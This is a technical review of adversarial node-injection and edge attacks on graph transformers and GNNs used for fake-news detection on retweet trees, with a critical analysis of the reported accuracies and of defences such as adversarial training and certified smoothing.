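| Celebrity retweet trees | 5,464 | 58 | Node injection | Five transformers, GCN |

GPS-GCN is a variant of GPS that uses a GCN for message passing. All the attacks are white-box evasion attacks. For each dataset, Foth and colleagues attacked the first 50 test graphs and repeated each attack with four random seeds.

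Their main plots show the strongest of nine attacks at each budget, including attacks designed on other models. They tabulate accuracy only for Graphormer, GRIT and SAN. Those tables cover attacks designed for the model itself and a random search, so an attack transferred from another model could lower some of the tabulated accuracies.

### What one extra retweet can do

The injected accounts are copies of real users from other trees. The search leaves out the roots of those trees because a root also carries features of the story. The attacked graph must also remain a tree. If the search links a new account to two genuine users, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 for example, the program keeps the stronger link and drops the other.

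The attacker can therefore choose only who retweets the story and whom they retweet it from. The attack also left the trees' homophily almost unchanged.

The budget is a percentage of the edges. Software often stores a two-way link as two edges, but figures from the CLUSTER experiments show that the budget counts each link once. Foth and colleagues equate a budget of 2% with 40 changes on average, which implies 2,000 edges per graph. With 117 nodes, that is about 34 links per node if each link counts once, and 17 if it counts twice. They also describe 18 to 28 changes as between half of a target's neighbourhood and all of it, which fits 34 links but not 17.

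An average celebrity tree has 58 nodes and therefore 57 links, so a 2% budget allows about one retweet and a 10% budget about six. An average political tree has 130 links, so a 2% budget allows two or three retweets and a 10% budget allows thirteen.

For a typical celebrity story, the 2% budget with which Foth and colleagues could halve a model's accuracy is therefore one extra retweet, by a user the attacker chooses with full knowledge of the model. An attacker would need to add more retweets to a widely shared story, because the budget grows with the size of the retweet tree.

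Only the most fragile models lose that much. In the tabulated tests on political trees, Graphormer and SAN kept well over half their accuracy at five times that budget.

### Graphormer, GRIT and SAN under injection

The table gives the lowest accuracy under any listed attack with a 10% budget. The share of reversed verdicts assumes that the attack never corrected a wrong verdict. The last column gives a rough 95% range, calculated here from the number of trees.

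| Model and trees | No attack | Under attack | Correct verdicts reversed | Range for accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphormer, political | 92.0% | 66.5% | 28% | 53–78% |
| Graphormer, celebrity | 98.0% | 38.0% | 61% | 26–52% |
| GRIT, political | 98.0% | 34.5% | 65% | 23–48% |
| GRIT, celebrity | 84.0% | 73.5% | 13% | 60–84% |
| SAN, political | 86.0% | 77.0% | 10% | 64–86% |
| SAN, celebrity | 98.0% | 87.5% | 11% | 76–94% |

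An accuracy of 34.5% means that the detector misclassifies about two trees in three. GRIT on political news and Graphormer on celebrity news both did worse than random guessing, which would be right half the time on average with two classes.

The ranking of the three transformers changes with the dataset. GRIT was the weakest on political trees, while Graphormer was by far the weakest on celebrity trees. GRIT and SAN both lost 10.5 points on celebrity trees, but GRIT started and finished 14 points lower. Foth and colleagues found that no transformer was consistently the most robust.

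GRIT's resistance may differ between the datasets partly because its architecture did too. Foth and colleagues tuned each model separately for each dataset. On the political trees, GRIT had two layers of width 9 and averaged the node representations at the end. On the celebrity trees, it had six layers of width 18 and summed them. Pooling can't explain the difference by itself, because averaging should dilute the effect of an injected account, yet GRIT was far less resistant on the political trees, where it used averaging.

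The amount of training data also differed. The models trained on 20% of each dataset, or about 63 political trees and 1,093 celebrity trees. A network trained on only 63 trees may rely on a few features of the sharers that happen to separate fake stories from real ones. Another training run might result in reliance on different features, making the network easier or harder to attack.

### How much can 50 trees show?

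The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ trees is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Graphormer's 38% on 50 celebrity trees has a standard error of 6.9 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

The study's error bars measure variation between four seeds on the same 50 trees. Graphormer's 38.0% has a standard deviation of 0.0 because every run left exactly 19 of those trees correctly classified, but another 50 trees could have given 30% or 50%. The accuracies without an attack do not vary between seeds either, which suggests that the study reran only the attack with each seed and did not retrain the models. If so, neither the error bars nor the ranges in the table include the variation between training runs.

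The largest differences are much too big to be sampling error. SAN classified about 25 more of the 50 celebrity trees correctly than Graphormer did, and Graphormer classified 16 more political trees correctly than GRIT did. SAN and Graphormer differ by only about five political trees, and the standard error of that difference would be about nine percentage points if the two models had been tested on separate samples. They were tested on the same trees, so a tree-by-tree comparison could be more precise, but the tables give only totals.

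The celebrity news test set has about 3,800 trees, so a larger sample was available. Foth and colleagues say that attacking one graph took between a few seconds and a few minutes. At one minute each, attacking the whole test set would take more than two and a half days for a single model, budget and seed. Attacking a few hundred trees would have been feasible, and using 200 would have halved the standard error.

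### Is SAN really harder to attack?

SAN looks like the most robust of the three transformers, but it barely used global attention on these trees. Its $\gamma$ setting gave unlinked nodes a combined 1.4% of the attention on political trees and 0.4% on celebrity trees, compared with 9% on CLUSTER.

In the earlier example of a tree with 131 accounts, an injected account with a score of 3 got 13% of each account's attention. In SAN, it would get only about 13% of 1.4%, or 0.2%, from accounts it has no link to. It would therefore influence the model mostly through its own link, the positional encodings and the pooling.

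On retweet trees, then, SAN behaves much like an attention network restricted to neighbours, with Laplacian encodings added. Its small losses are not evidence that global attention protects a model, and might even mean that limiting global attention helps, though SAN also differs from Graphormer and GRIT in its encodings and tuning. Training SAN with several values of $\gamma$ and attacking each version would separate these explanations.

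The attacks on SAN also seem to have been weak. Gradients gave no advantage on celebrity trees, where random search did more damage than the best gradient attack, though only by a single tree. On Graphormer, gradients beat random search by 23.5 points on the same trees.

On political trees, SAN's accuracy was 83.5% under the full attack and fell to 77.5% when the attack left out the approximation for the Laplacian encodings. The plots in the 2024 version used the full attack, and Foth and colleagues acknowledge there that much stronger attacks on SAN are possible.

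They suspect that the approximation breaks down when the attack adds nodes. The formula for the Laplacian gives a plausible reason. Suppose a candidate's only link has probability $p$ and leads to an account with $d$ links. The candidate's degree is then also $p$, so the size of the Laplacian entry for the pair is

$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{p\,(d+p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{p}{d+p}}.$$

With $d=4$, the entry is 0.45 for a link with a probability of 100% and 0.05 for one with a probability of 1%. The square root rises most steeply near zero, where every candidate starts. An approximation that assumes small changes to the Laplacian is likely to be poor there, even for tiny changes in the link's probability.

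Edge attacks on SAN had similar problems. Foth and colleagues compared their attack with Nettack, an older edge-changing method, in tests on single CLUSTER nodes. Their attack was much stronger on all the transformers when it could change at most half as many edges as the target node had. With larger budgets it was still stronger on GRIT and GPS, but Nettack did well against SAN and Polynormer. On Reddit Threads, where tuning gave SAN's unlinked nodes about 0.005% of the attention, changes designed on a GCN also worked better against SAN than the attack designed for it. A better attack would probably lower SAN's accuracy on the retweet trees too.

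### How does the GCN compare?

Foth and colleagues publish the injection results for GCN, GPS and Polynormer only as curves. In the 2024 version, they write that the GCN was considerably more robust on the retweet trees than Graphormer, GRIT and SAN as a group. In the later version, which includes GPS and Polynormer, they write more cautiously that transformers can be catastrophically fragile and in some cases do even worse than message-passing networks.

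The GCN's advantage may be partly due to how Foth and colleagues ran the attack. Their search considers 1,000 possible links at a time. A GCN could handle a larger block, which would let the attack compare more candidate accounts, but they kept the size the same for comparability. The attack on the GCN may therefore have been weaker than it could have been.

There may also be an opposite bias, because a GCN accepts fractional links. The attack therefore needs fewer approximations for a GCN than for Graphormer or SAN, and should get more accurate gradients. It is hard to say which effect is larger without a test that varies the block size.

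The retweet result goes against what *PEANUT* would suggest. *PEANUT* concludes that models are more vulnerable to injection when they rely more heavily on local neighbourhoods, which would make transformers more resistant, but it tested no transformers. Global attention also gives an injected account a route to every other account, which the GCN does not.

The trees are also an unusual setting for a GCN. Each injected account has exactly one link, and the attacker has to use real features, so an injected node can't overwhelm the GCN with extreme ones. The GCN might be much easier to attack if the attacker could choose features freely.

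### GAT and GATv2 on CLUSTER

Foth and colleagues attacked GAT and GATv2 alongside the transformers on only one dataset, CLUSTER. Both networks had 16 layers and eight attention heads, so they were similar in size to the GCN, which also had 16 layers. The attacker changed edges among existing nodes and did not inject new ones.

Foth and colleagues found little variation in robustness across the models on this dataset, and attacks designed on one model usually worked on the others. They attribute this to the task, which gives the model only six labelled nodes, one per cluster. When they inspected the attacks by hand, they found that most of the changed edges touched a labelled node. Any model that solves the task has to depend on these nodes, whatever its attention mechanism, so they are the best target for attacks on all the models.

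To remove this common weakness, Foth and colleagues also ran a constrained attack that couldn't change the labelled nodes' edges. The tables give the accuracy of three transformers at a budget of 1%, or about 20 changed edges per graph. For designed attacks, the figure is the lowest accuracy that any version reached.

| Model | No attack | Random | Designed | Random, constrained | Designed, constrained |
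|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphormer | 77.9% | 66.5% | 46.8% | 70.3% | 60.0% |
| GRIT | 79.0% | 69.1% | 44.1% | 72.3% | 65.3% |
| SAN | 76.1% | 65.7% | 53.9% | 68.9% | 62.9% |

GRIT was the least accurate of the three under the unconstrained attack and the most accurate under the constrained one. The ranking of transformers on CLUSTER therefore depends on whether the attack must follow a rule about six nodes in each graph, and a ranking that included GAT and GATv2 could depend on it too.

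The main structural difference between these models, whether attention is global or limited to neighbours, also matters little on this dataset. An average CLUSTER node is linked to 34 of the other 116 nodes, so most pairs are probably within two links of each other. A 16-layer GAT can therefore pass information between any two connected nodes many times over, and global attention adds little reach. The difference would be far greater in a large, sparse citation network.

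CLUSTER also doesn't test how an injected node affects attention. An attacker who changes edges can't add a node with features that attract attention, and the number of nodes that share global attention stays the same. GAT, GATv2 and the transformers could therefore perform similarly on this task but very differently under injection.

### Do attacks carry over from one model to another?

An attacker who doesn't know which model a platform uses would have to design the attack on another model, and how well that works depends on the task. On CLUSTER, transferred attacks were about as strong as attacks designed for the victim model, and sometimes slightly stronger. Foth and colleagues suggest that a GCN gives a simpler optimisation problem, so an attack designed on it can find better edges than one that relies on a transformer's approximations.

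On the retweet trees, the choice of model mattered more. Attacks designed on Graphormer and GRIT transferred well on some datasets, but attacks designed on GPS transferred poorly to Graphormer. In the 2024 tests on celebrity trees, even the strongest transferred attack did much less damage to Graphormer than random search did.

That comparison favours random search, because it could try each candidate tree on Graphormer itself and keep the most damaging one, whereas a transferred attack is chosen without testing alternatives on Graphormer.

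An attacker without gradients can still use random search, which lowered Graphormer's accuracy on celebrity trees from 98.0% to 61.5% with about six injected accounts per tree. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's parameters, but must be able to see its scores for many possible trees. Fewer platforms would reveal those scores than would reveal a final verdict, but random search still requires less access than the white-box attack behind the 38.0% figure.

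### The comparison that is missing

Results for graph transformers and GAT from different studies are not directly comparable, because the attacks differed. In the *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, a GAT with normalisation kept 93.7% accuracy on Reddit under TDGIA, while in another study Graphormer fell to 38.0% on celebrity retweet trees. The attack on GAT used a GCN surrogate, whereas the attack on Graphormer used Graphormer's own gradients. The Reddit attack also spread its injected nodes over about 70,000 targets in one large graph, while the retweet attack concentrated on one small tree at a time.

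A fair test would attack GAT and GATv2 on the same retweet trees, with the same candidate accounts and budgets. This would take little new work, because the log-probability term that relaxes Polynormer's GAT layers would also work for GAT and GATv2. Polynormer's results can't replace this test, because the version used on celebrity trees had four global attention layers after its 13 local ones.

Graph transformers also need testing on the large citation networks where researchers have attacked GAT. Most of the five transformers need too much memory to run on networks that size, but researchers could test Polynormer there against an attacker who designs the injected nodes' features as well as their links.

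*ZeroGAR* (2026) tests a different family of models, which classify nodes in graphs they were not trained on. Under node injection, models built on GNNs lost an average of 19.2% of their original accuracy. Language models that read the graph as text lost 0.7%, and those that receive it as specially encoded tokens lost 7.0%.

*ZeroGAR* suggests that the language models did well because injection leaves the target node's own text intact. When the attacker altered text instead, the GNN-based models did better, losing 8.3% while both kinds of language model lost more than 20%. So although language models are transformers, their resistance to injection may not come from attention. A comparison between GAT and a graph transformer would have to give both models the same information about the target, or it would partly measure the difference in their inputs.

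## Which defences work against injected nodes?

About six copied accounts per tree were enough to make Graphormer misclassify most celebrity news stories. Adversarial training, which includes this kind of attack in the training process, can make the model more robust. Certification proves that no attack within a given budget can change a prediction. Other defences take less work, such as blocking new links to chosen nodes or changing how a model pools its nodes.

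### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the lowest loss on the training graphs. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest loss after the worst permitted injection:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(G,y)} \ \max_{G'\in\Phi_b(G)} L\big(f_\theta(G'),y\big).$$

Here $\Phi_b(G)$ is again the set of graphs that an attacker could produce from $G$ with budget $b$, and $y$ is the correct label. The inner maximisation attacks the current model, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to resist that attack. In practice, training uses the worst injection that a gradient search finds, so if the search is weak, the model may learn to resist only weak attacks.

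Running a full attack before every weight update takes a lot of computation, because a ten-step attack needs ten gradients and the update needs one more. Foth and colleagues therefore adapted "free" adversarial training, a 2019 method. It uses the same small batch of training graphs several times in a row, with one attack step and one weight update each time. With ten repeats, the attack still gets ten steps, but the weights also change ten times, so each update needs only two gradients. Training makes proportionally fewer passes through the data to keep the total number of updates the same.

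The attack step uses fractional links, as in the attacks on trained transformers. For the weight update, the program samples an ordinary graph from the link probabilities, so the model never trains on fractional links.

The method is still slow for graph transformers, because the program has to attack the graphs in a batch one at a time. Foth and colleagues estimate that it takes at least $2|B|$ times as many model evaluations as ordinary training, where $|B|$ is the number of graphs in a batch, so a batch of 32 takes at least 64 times as many. Most of the increase comes from losing parallel processing, since each graph needs only two evaluations per update. The program also has to recalculate the positional encodings for every attacked graph, whereas ordinary training can calculate them once in advance.

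### Why did Graphormer benefit more than the GCN?

Foth and colleagues applied this adversarial training to Graphormer and a GCN, then attacked both with injected accounts. Graphormer became much more robust on the political and celebrity trees. The GCN gained little and did far worse than Graphormer under attack. They published these results only as curves.

The proposed explanation for Graphormer's resistance is that it can learn how much attention to give each node, while a GCN's weights are determined by the links. In the worked example with four genuine neighbours, the injected node's message has a weight of 0.289 whatever the GCN learns. Training can only change how the GCN scores features, so making a harmful feature count for less in the injected node also makes it count for less in genuine nodes. Graphormer can instead learn to give less attention to nodes with a suspicious combination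 of features.

An earlier study of edge changes supports this explanation. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023), Gosch, Geisler and colleagues attributed the limited success of adversarial training to message passing that can't adjust to attacked graphs. Training worked much better when the network could learn its graph filter, the rule for how information spreads along the links. The benchmark results for GAT also fit this explanation, since adversarial training almost eliminated its losses on AMiner's least-connected papers.

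Comparing Graphormer with a GCN can't show that attention caused the difference, because Graphormer also uses path lengths and a virtual node, and it had more layers. When Foth and colleagues tuned the models for ordinary training on the political trees, Graphormer had six layers of width 40 and the GCN had two of width 473. The GCN was therefore wide enough, but it may have had too few layers. Graphormer also had more room to improve. A better test of the attention explanation would be to train GAT, GATv2 and a GCN of the same depth in the same way.

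The attacks used in training relied on the same gradient search as the main attack on the trained models, so the model may have learned to resist this search better than others. Attacks transferred from other transformers sometimes did more damage than attacks built from a model's own gradients, so they are a useful check. The training attacks also injected only copies of real accounts, so they give little evidence of how well the defence works against an attacker who can choose features freely.

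### Certification by random deletion

A certificate doesn't depend on finding the strongest attack. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) develops one for injection attacks using randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of the input and takes a majority vote. To make each copy, the program deletes each link with probability $p_e$ and, for each node, deletes all its links at once with probability $p_n$. An injected node therefore loses all its links in many of the copies.

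Suppose the attacker adds one node with $\tau$ links. The node loses all its links if the program deletes the node itself. Otherwise, each link disappears if the program deletes either the link or the genuine node at the other end. The probability that no injected link survives is

$$q=p_n+(1-p_n)\,(p_e+p_n-p_e p_n)^{\tau}.$$

Suppose the program deletes each node with probability $p_n=0.8$ and each link with probability $p_e=0.5$, and the injected node has three links. If the program keeps the injected node, each of its links disappears with probability $0.5+0.8-0.4=0.9$. The probability that the injected node is deleted or loses all three links is therefore $q=0.8+0.2\times0.9^3$, or 94.6%. It keeps at least one link in only 5.4% of the copies.

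In the other 94.6%, the injected node has no effect, so the votes are the same as they would be without an attack. The certificate assumes that all the remaining votes go to the strongest rival class. If the original vote was 60% to 40%, the result is:

| Class | Share of votes without an attack | Share in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 60% | 0.946 × 60% = 56.7% |
| Strongest rival | 40% | 0.946 × 40% + 5.4% = 43.3% |

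The prediction stays the same whatever features the attacker chooses and wherever the three links go. For $\rho$ injected nodes, the chance that none keeps a link is $q^\rho$, and the prediction is safe if

$$q^{\rho}\,(p_A-p_B+1)>1,$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the original vote shares of the predicted class and its strongest rival. With a vote of 60% to 40%, the guarantee covers up to three such nodes. With a unanimous vote it covers 12, and with 13 it always fails because $q^{\rho}$ drops below one half.

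Deleting only links works much less well, because deleting a whole node removes all of its links at once. If $p_n=0$ and $p_e=0.9$, each link disappears just as often as in the example, but all three disappear together in only 73% of the copies. Even a unanimous vote would then be safe against only two injected nodes.

### What accuracy can a certificate guarantee?

Lai and colleagues tested the method on a GCN with 100,000 random copies per graph. Certified accuracy is the share of test papers that the model classifies correctly and whose predictions no permitted injection can change. Since the vote shares are estimates from random copies, each guarantee holds with 99% confidence. These are the best results for evasion attacks across the deletion rates they tried:

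| Data and links per injected node | No attack | Certified, 3 nodes | Certified, 10 nodes | Link deletion only, 3 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, up to 5 links | 73.5% | 73.0% | 72.9% | 0% |
| Cora-ML, up to 10 links | 73.5% | 73.0% | 72.1% | 0% |
| Citeseer, up to 5 links | 67.4% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 0% |
| Citeseer, up to 10 links | 67.4% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 0% |

The certificates lower accuracy somewhat when there is no attack. With link deletion alone, the smoothed GCN was 80.9% accurate on Cora-ML and 70.5% on Citeseer, but it had no guarantee against three injected nodes.

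These numbers are less impressive than they look, because the random deletions are as likely to remove every link from a genuine paper with five links as from a fake one with five. Certifying any paper against ten injected nodes with five links each requires deleting so many links that a genuine paper with five loses all of them in at least 93% of the copies. On Cora-ML, the certificate could withstand about 100 injected nodes on average, counting papers it couldn't certify as zero. According to the formula, that requires a genuine paper with five links to lose them all in more than 99% of the copies.

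Most votes in these tests therefore came from copies in which the GCN had little input besides the paper's own features. This also explains why certified accuracy barely falls as the number of injected nodes grows. A certificate is useful only if the smoothed model is more accurate than a network that ignores the graph, and Lai and colleagues kept only deletion rates that met this condition.

### Certificates against poisoning

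The same argument works for poisoning if the program trains a separate model on every random copy. Lai and colleagues used 1,000 copies for this setting, so one certificate requires 1,000 trained models. They leave isolated nodes out of training, so the models may classify such nodes badly. In one version, a model therefore doesn't vote on a paper that has lost all its links.

With ten injected nodes of up to five links each, this version certified 55.4% of test papers on Cora-ML and 42.8% on Citeseer. Counting the votes on isolated papers gave 35.1% and 32.1%. The higher figures require the extra assumption that the attacker never adds more links to a genuine node than the node already has, so they don't cover an attacker who adds two fake neighbours to a user with one friend.

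Lai and colleagues also applied the method to film recommendations, where the injected nodes are fake users. Without an attack, 20.9% of the recommended films matched films that users had rated. With ten fake users each rating up to ten films, the method could guarantee a match for only 1.8% of recommendations.

They also measured accuracy under a real attack, the harmonious attack that keeps injected nodes similar to their neighbours. These are results on Cora-ML with up to five links per injected node:

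| Model | No attack | Attack with 50 nodes | Certified against 10 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.6% | 76.4% | No certificate |
| GNNGuard | 79.2% | 74.5% | No certificate |
| Smoothing with $p_e=0.1$, $p_n=0.7$ | 81.4% | 80.8% | 0% |
| Smoothing with $p_e=0.1$, $p_n=0.9$, no votes on isolated papers | 78.4% | 76.2% | 53.3% |

Moderate deletion gave the best accuracy under attack but no guarantee. Heavier deletion gave a guarantee, but its accuracy under this attack was no better than an undefended GCN's. The attack lowered the GCN's accuracy by only about five points, and Lai and colleagues don't describe adapting it to the random deletions. The 80.8% accuracy under attack is therefore weak evidence that the defence would resist a determined attacker. The certified accuracy of 53.3% is lower but is stronger evidence, because it holds for every attack within the certificate's budget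 and assumptions.

### Certifying many nodes together

The certificate above lets the attacked graph differ for each target, while the collective certificate that Lai and colleagues published in 2024 assumes a single attacked graph for all targets. In a message-passing network, an injected node can affect a target only if at least one path between them survives the deletions with all its nodes and links. The collective certificate calculates an upper limit on the probability of this for each target. If the limit is less than half the gap between the target's two largest vote shares, the prediction is safe.

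Their best result on Citeseer used $p_e=0.9$ and $p_n=0.8$. The chance that a message gets through is at most $0.1\times0.2$, or 2%, for a direct link and 0.04% for a path of two links. If the vote for a target is unanimous, an attacker using only direct links needs $1-0.98^n\ge0.5$ to threaten it, which takes 35 links. An attacker with 140 injected nodes of four links each has 560 links, enough for at most 16 such targets. If the attacker can use a new graph for each target, all 140 nodes can link to that target, and the upper limit on the chance that at least one message gets through rises to 94%.

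This explains the earlier difference, where the method certified 81.2% of predictions when it treated them together and none when it treated them separately. Both figures are for 140 injected nodes, which is 6.6% of Citeseer's 2,110 papers, although the paper's abstract gives 5%. The 81.2% was measured on 100 targets that the model already classified correctly, so it is not an accuracy.

The exact calculation is too slow for large attacks, so Lai and colleagues let the hypothetical attacker use fractions of links. This can only overstate the damage, so the guarantee still holds, and the calculation takes about a minute with 140 injected nodes. But the approximation weakens the certificate against small attacks. On Cora-ML, with 100 injected nodes and both deletion rates at 90%, certifying nodes separately covered all the targets, while the collective method covered 90%. An operator can calculate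 both certificates from the same votes and use the better one.

### Blocking links to chosen nodes

An operator could also stop anyone from adding or removing links at a few important nodes. Tao, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Adversarial Immunization for Certifiable Robustness*, call this immunisation. Their method calculates how much protecting each candidate node would increase the sum of the worst-case margins between the correct class and its rivals across the whole graph. It protects the best candidate, updates the calculation and repeats.

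Protecting 5% of nodes increased the number of certifiably robust nodes by 79% to 294% on three datasets. These certificates cover edge changes by an attacker who knows which nodes are protected, but they don't cover injected nodes. They also limit the attacker's changes at each node to its number of edges minus six, so the attacker can't change any edges at a node with six or fewer. Poorly connected nodes are the easiest targets for injection, so the gains may not apply to injection attacks.

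In a test with Metattack, which also changes edges, protecting 5% of a small Reddit graph raised accuracy under attack from 67.2% to 82.1%. Accuracy without an attack was 90.1%. On Cora-ML, GNNGuard did slightly better than immunisation, with 76.7% accuracy compared with 76.1%. Tao and colleagues also report good results against injection.

Unlike adversarial training, immunisation doesn't change the model, so accuracy without an attack stays the same. However, it restricts users, because a protected account can't accept new friends any more than it can accept fake followers. The attacker can still influence the account, though more weakly, by linking to one of its unprotected neighbours.

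### Normalisation, pooling and similarity filters

Layer normalisation adds little computation and works with any of these models. It seems to explain much of GAT's resistance on the benchmark's Reddit graph. The benchmark tested it under injection, but only with transferred attacks, so its effect against an adaptive attacker is unknown.

In graph classification, a model could limit an injected node's effect on pooling by taking the median of each feature across the nodes instead of the sum or average. In a retweet tree with 131 accounts, the median is the 66th smallest value, and three injected accounts can move it by at most two places, however extreme their values are.

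Pooling with the median protects only the last step, because injected accounts may already have changed the genuine accounts' representations through links or attention. The median could also hide a few genuine accounts that show a story is fake. Foth and colleagues didn't test robust pooling, so their results don't show how much it would help.

Similarity filters would have done little to protect the retweet trees. None of the attacked test trees had a homophily score below the lowest seen in training, so a filter set at that score would have removed nothing.

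### Which defences suit attention models?

GAT and GATv2 exchange information only along links, so both kinds of certificate apply to them without changes to the model. The 2024 experiments included GAT as well as GCN. Graph transformers are harder to certify because an injected node that has lost all its links can still receive attention. The argument for certifying single nodes would hold for them if the program dropped every isolated node, except the one it is classifying, before running the transformer. The collective certificate would still need a new proof, because the existing proof relies on counting paths and global attention doesn't follow paths.

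Global attention also weakens immunisation, because blocking links to a target doesn't stop the target from attending to an injected node.

| Defence | Test under injection | Attacks designed for the defended model | GAT and GATv2 | Graph transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Graphormer, GCN and, in the benchmark, GAT | Yes for Graphormer and GCN, no for GAT | Works as it is | Works, but the attack needs a relaxed model |
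| Certificate for single nodes | Proof, with tests on GCN | Covers all attacks within the budget | Works as it is | Must drop isolated nodes first |
| Collective certificate | Proof, with tests on GCN and GAT | Covers all attacks within the budget | Works as it is | Needs a new proof |
| Immunisation | Yes, but the certificates cover only edge changes | Only in the certificates | Blocking works, but the certificates are for another model | Blocks links but not attention |
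| Layer normalisation | Yes | No | Works as it is | Works as it is |
| Median pooling | None in these studies | No | Graph classification only | Needs pooling over the nodes |

Adversarial training takes a lot of extra computation, but only during training, and the finished model runs at its normal speed. Smoothing has to classify a new set of randomized copies whenever the graph changes. If a GNN takes a hundredth of a second to classify a graph, 100,000 copies take about 17 minutes. A transformer would take longer, since it also needs new positional encodings for almost every copy. If each of the 1,000 models in a poisoning certificate takes one minute to train, training them all takes about 17 hours.
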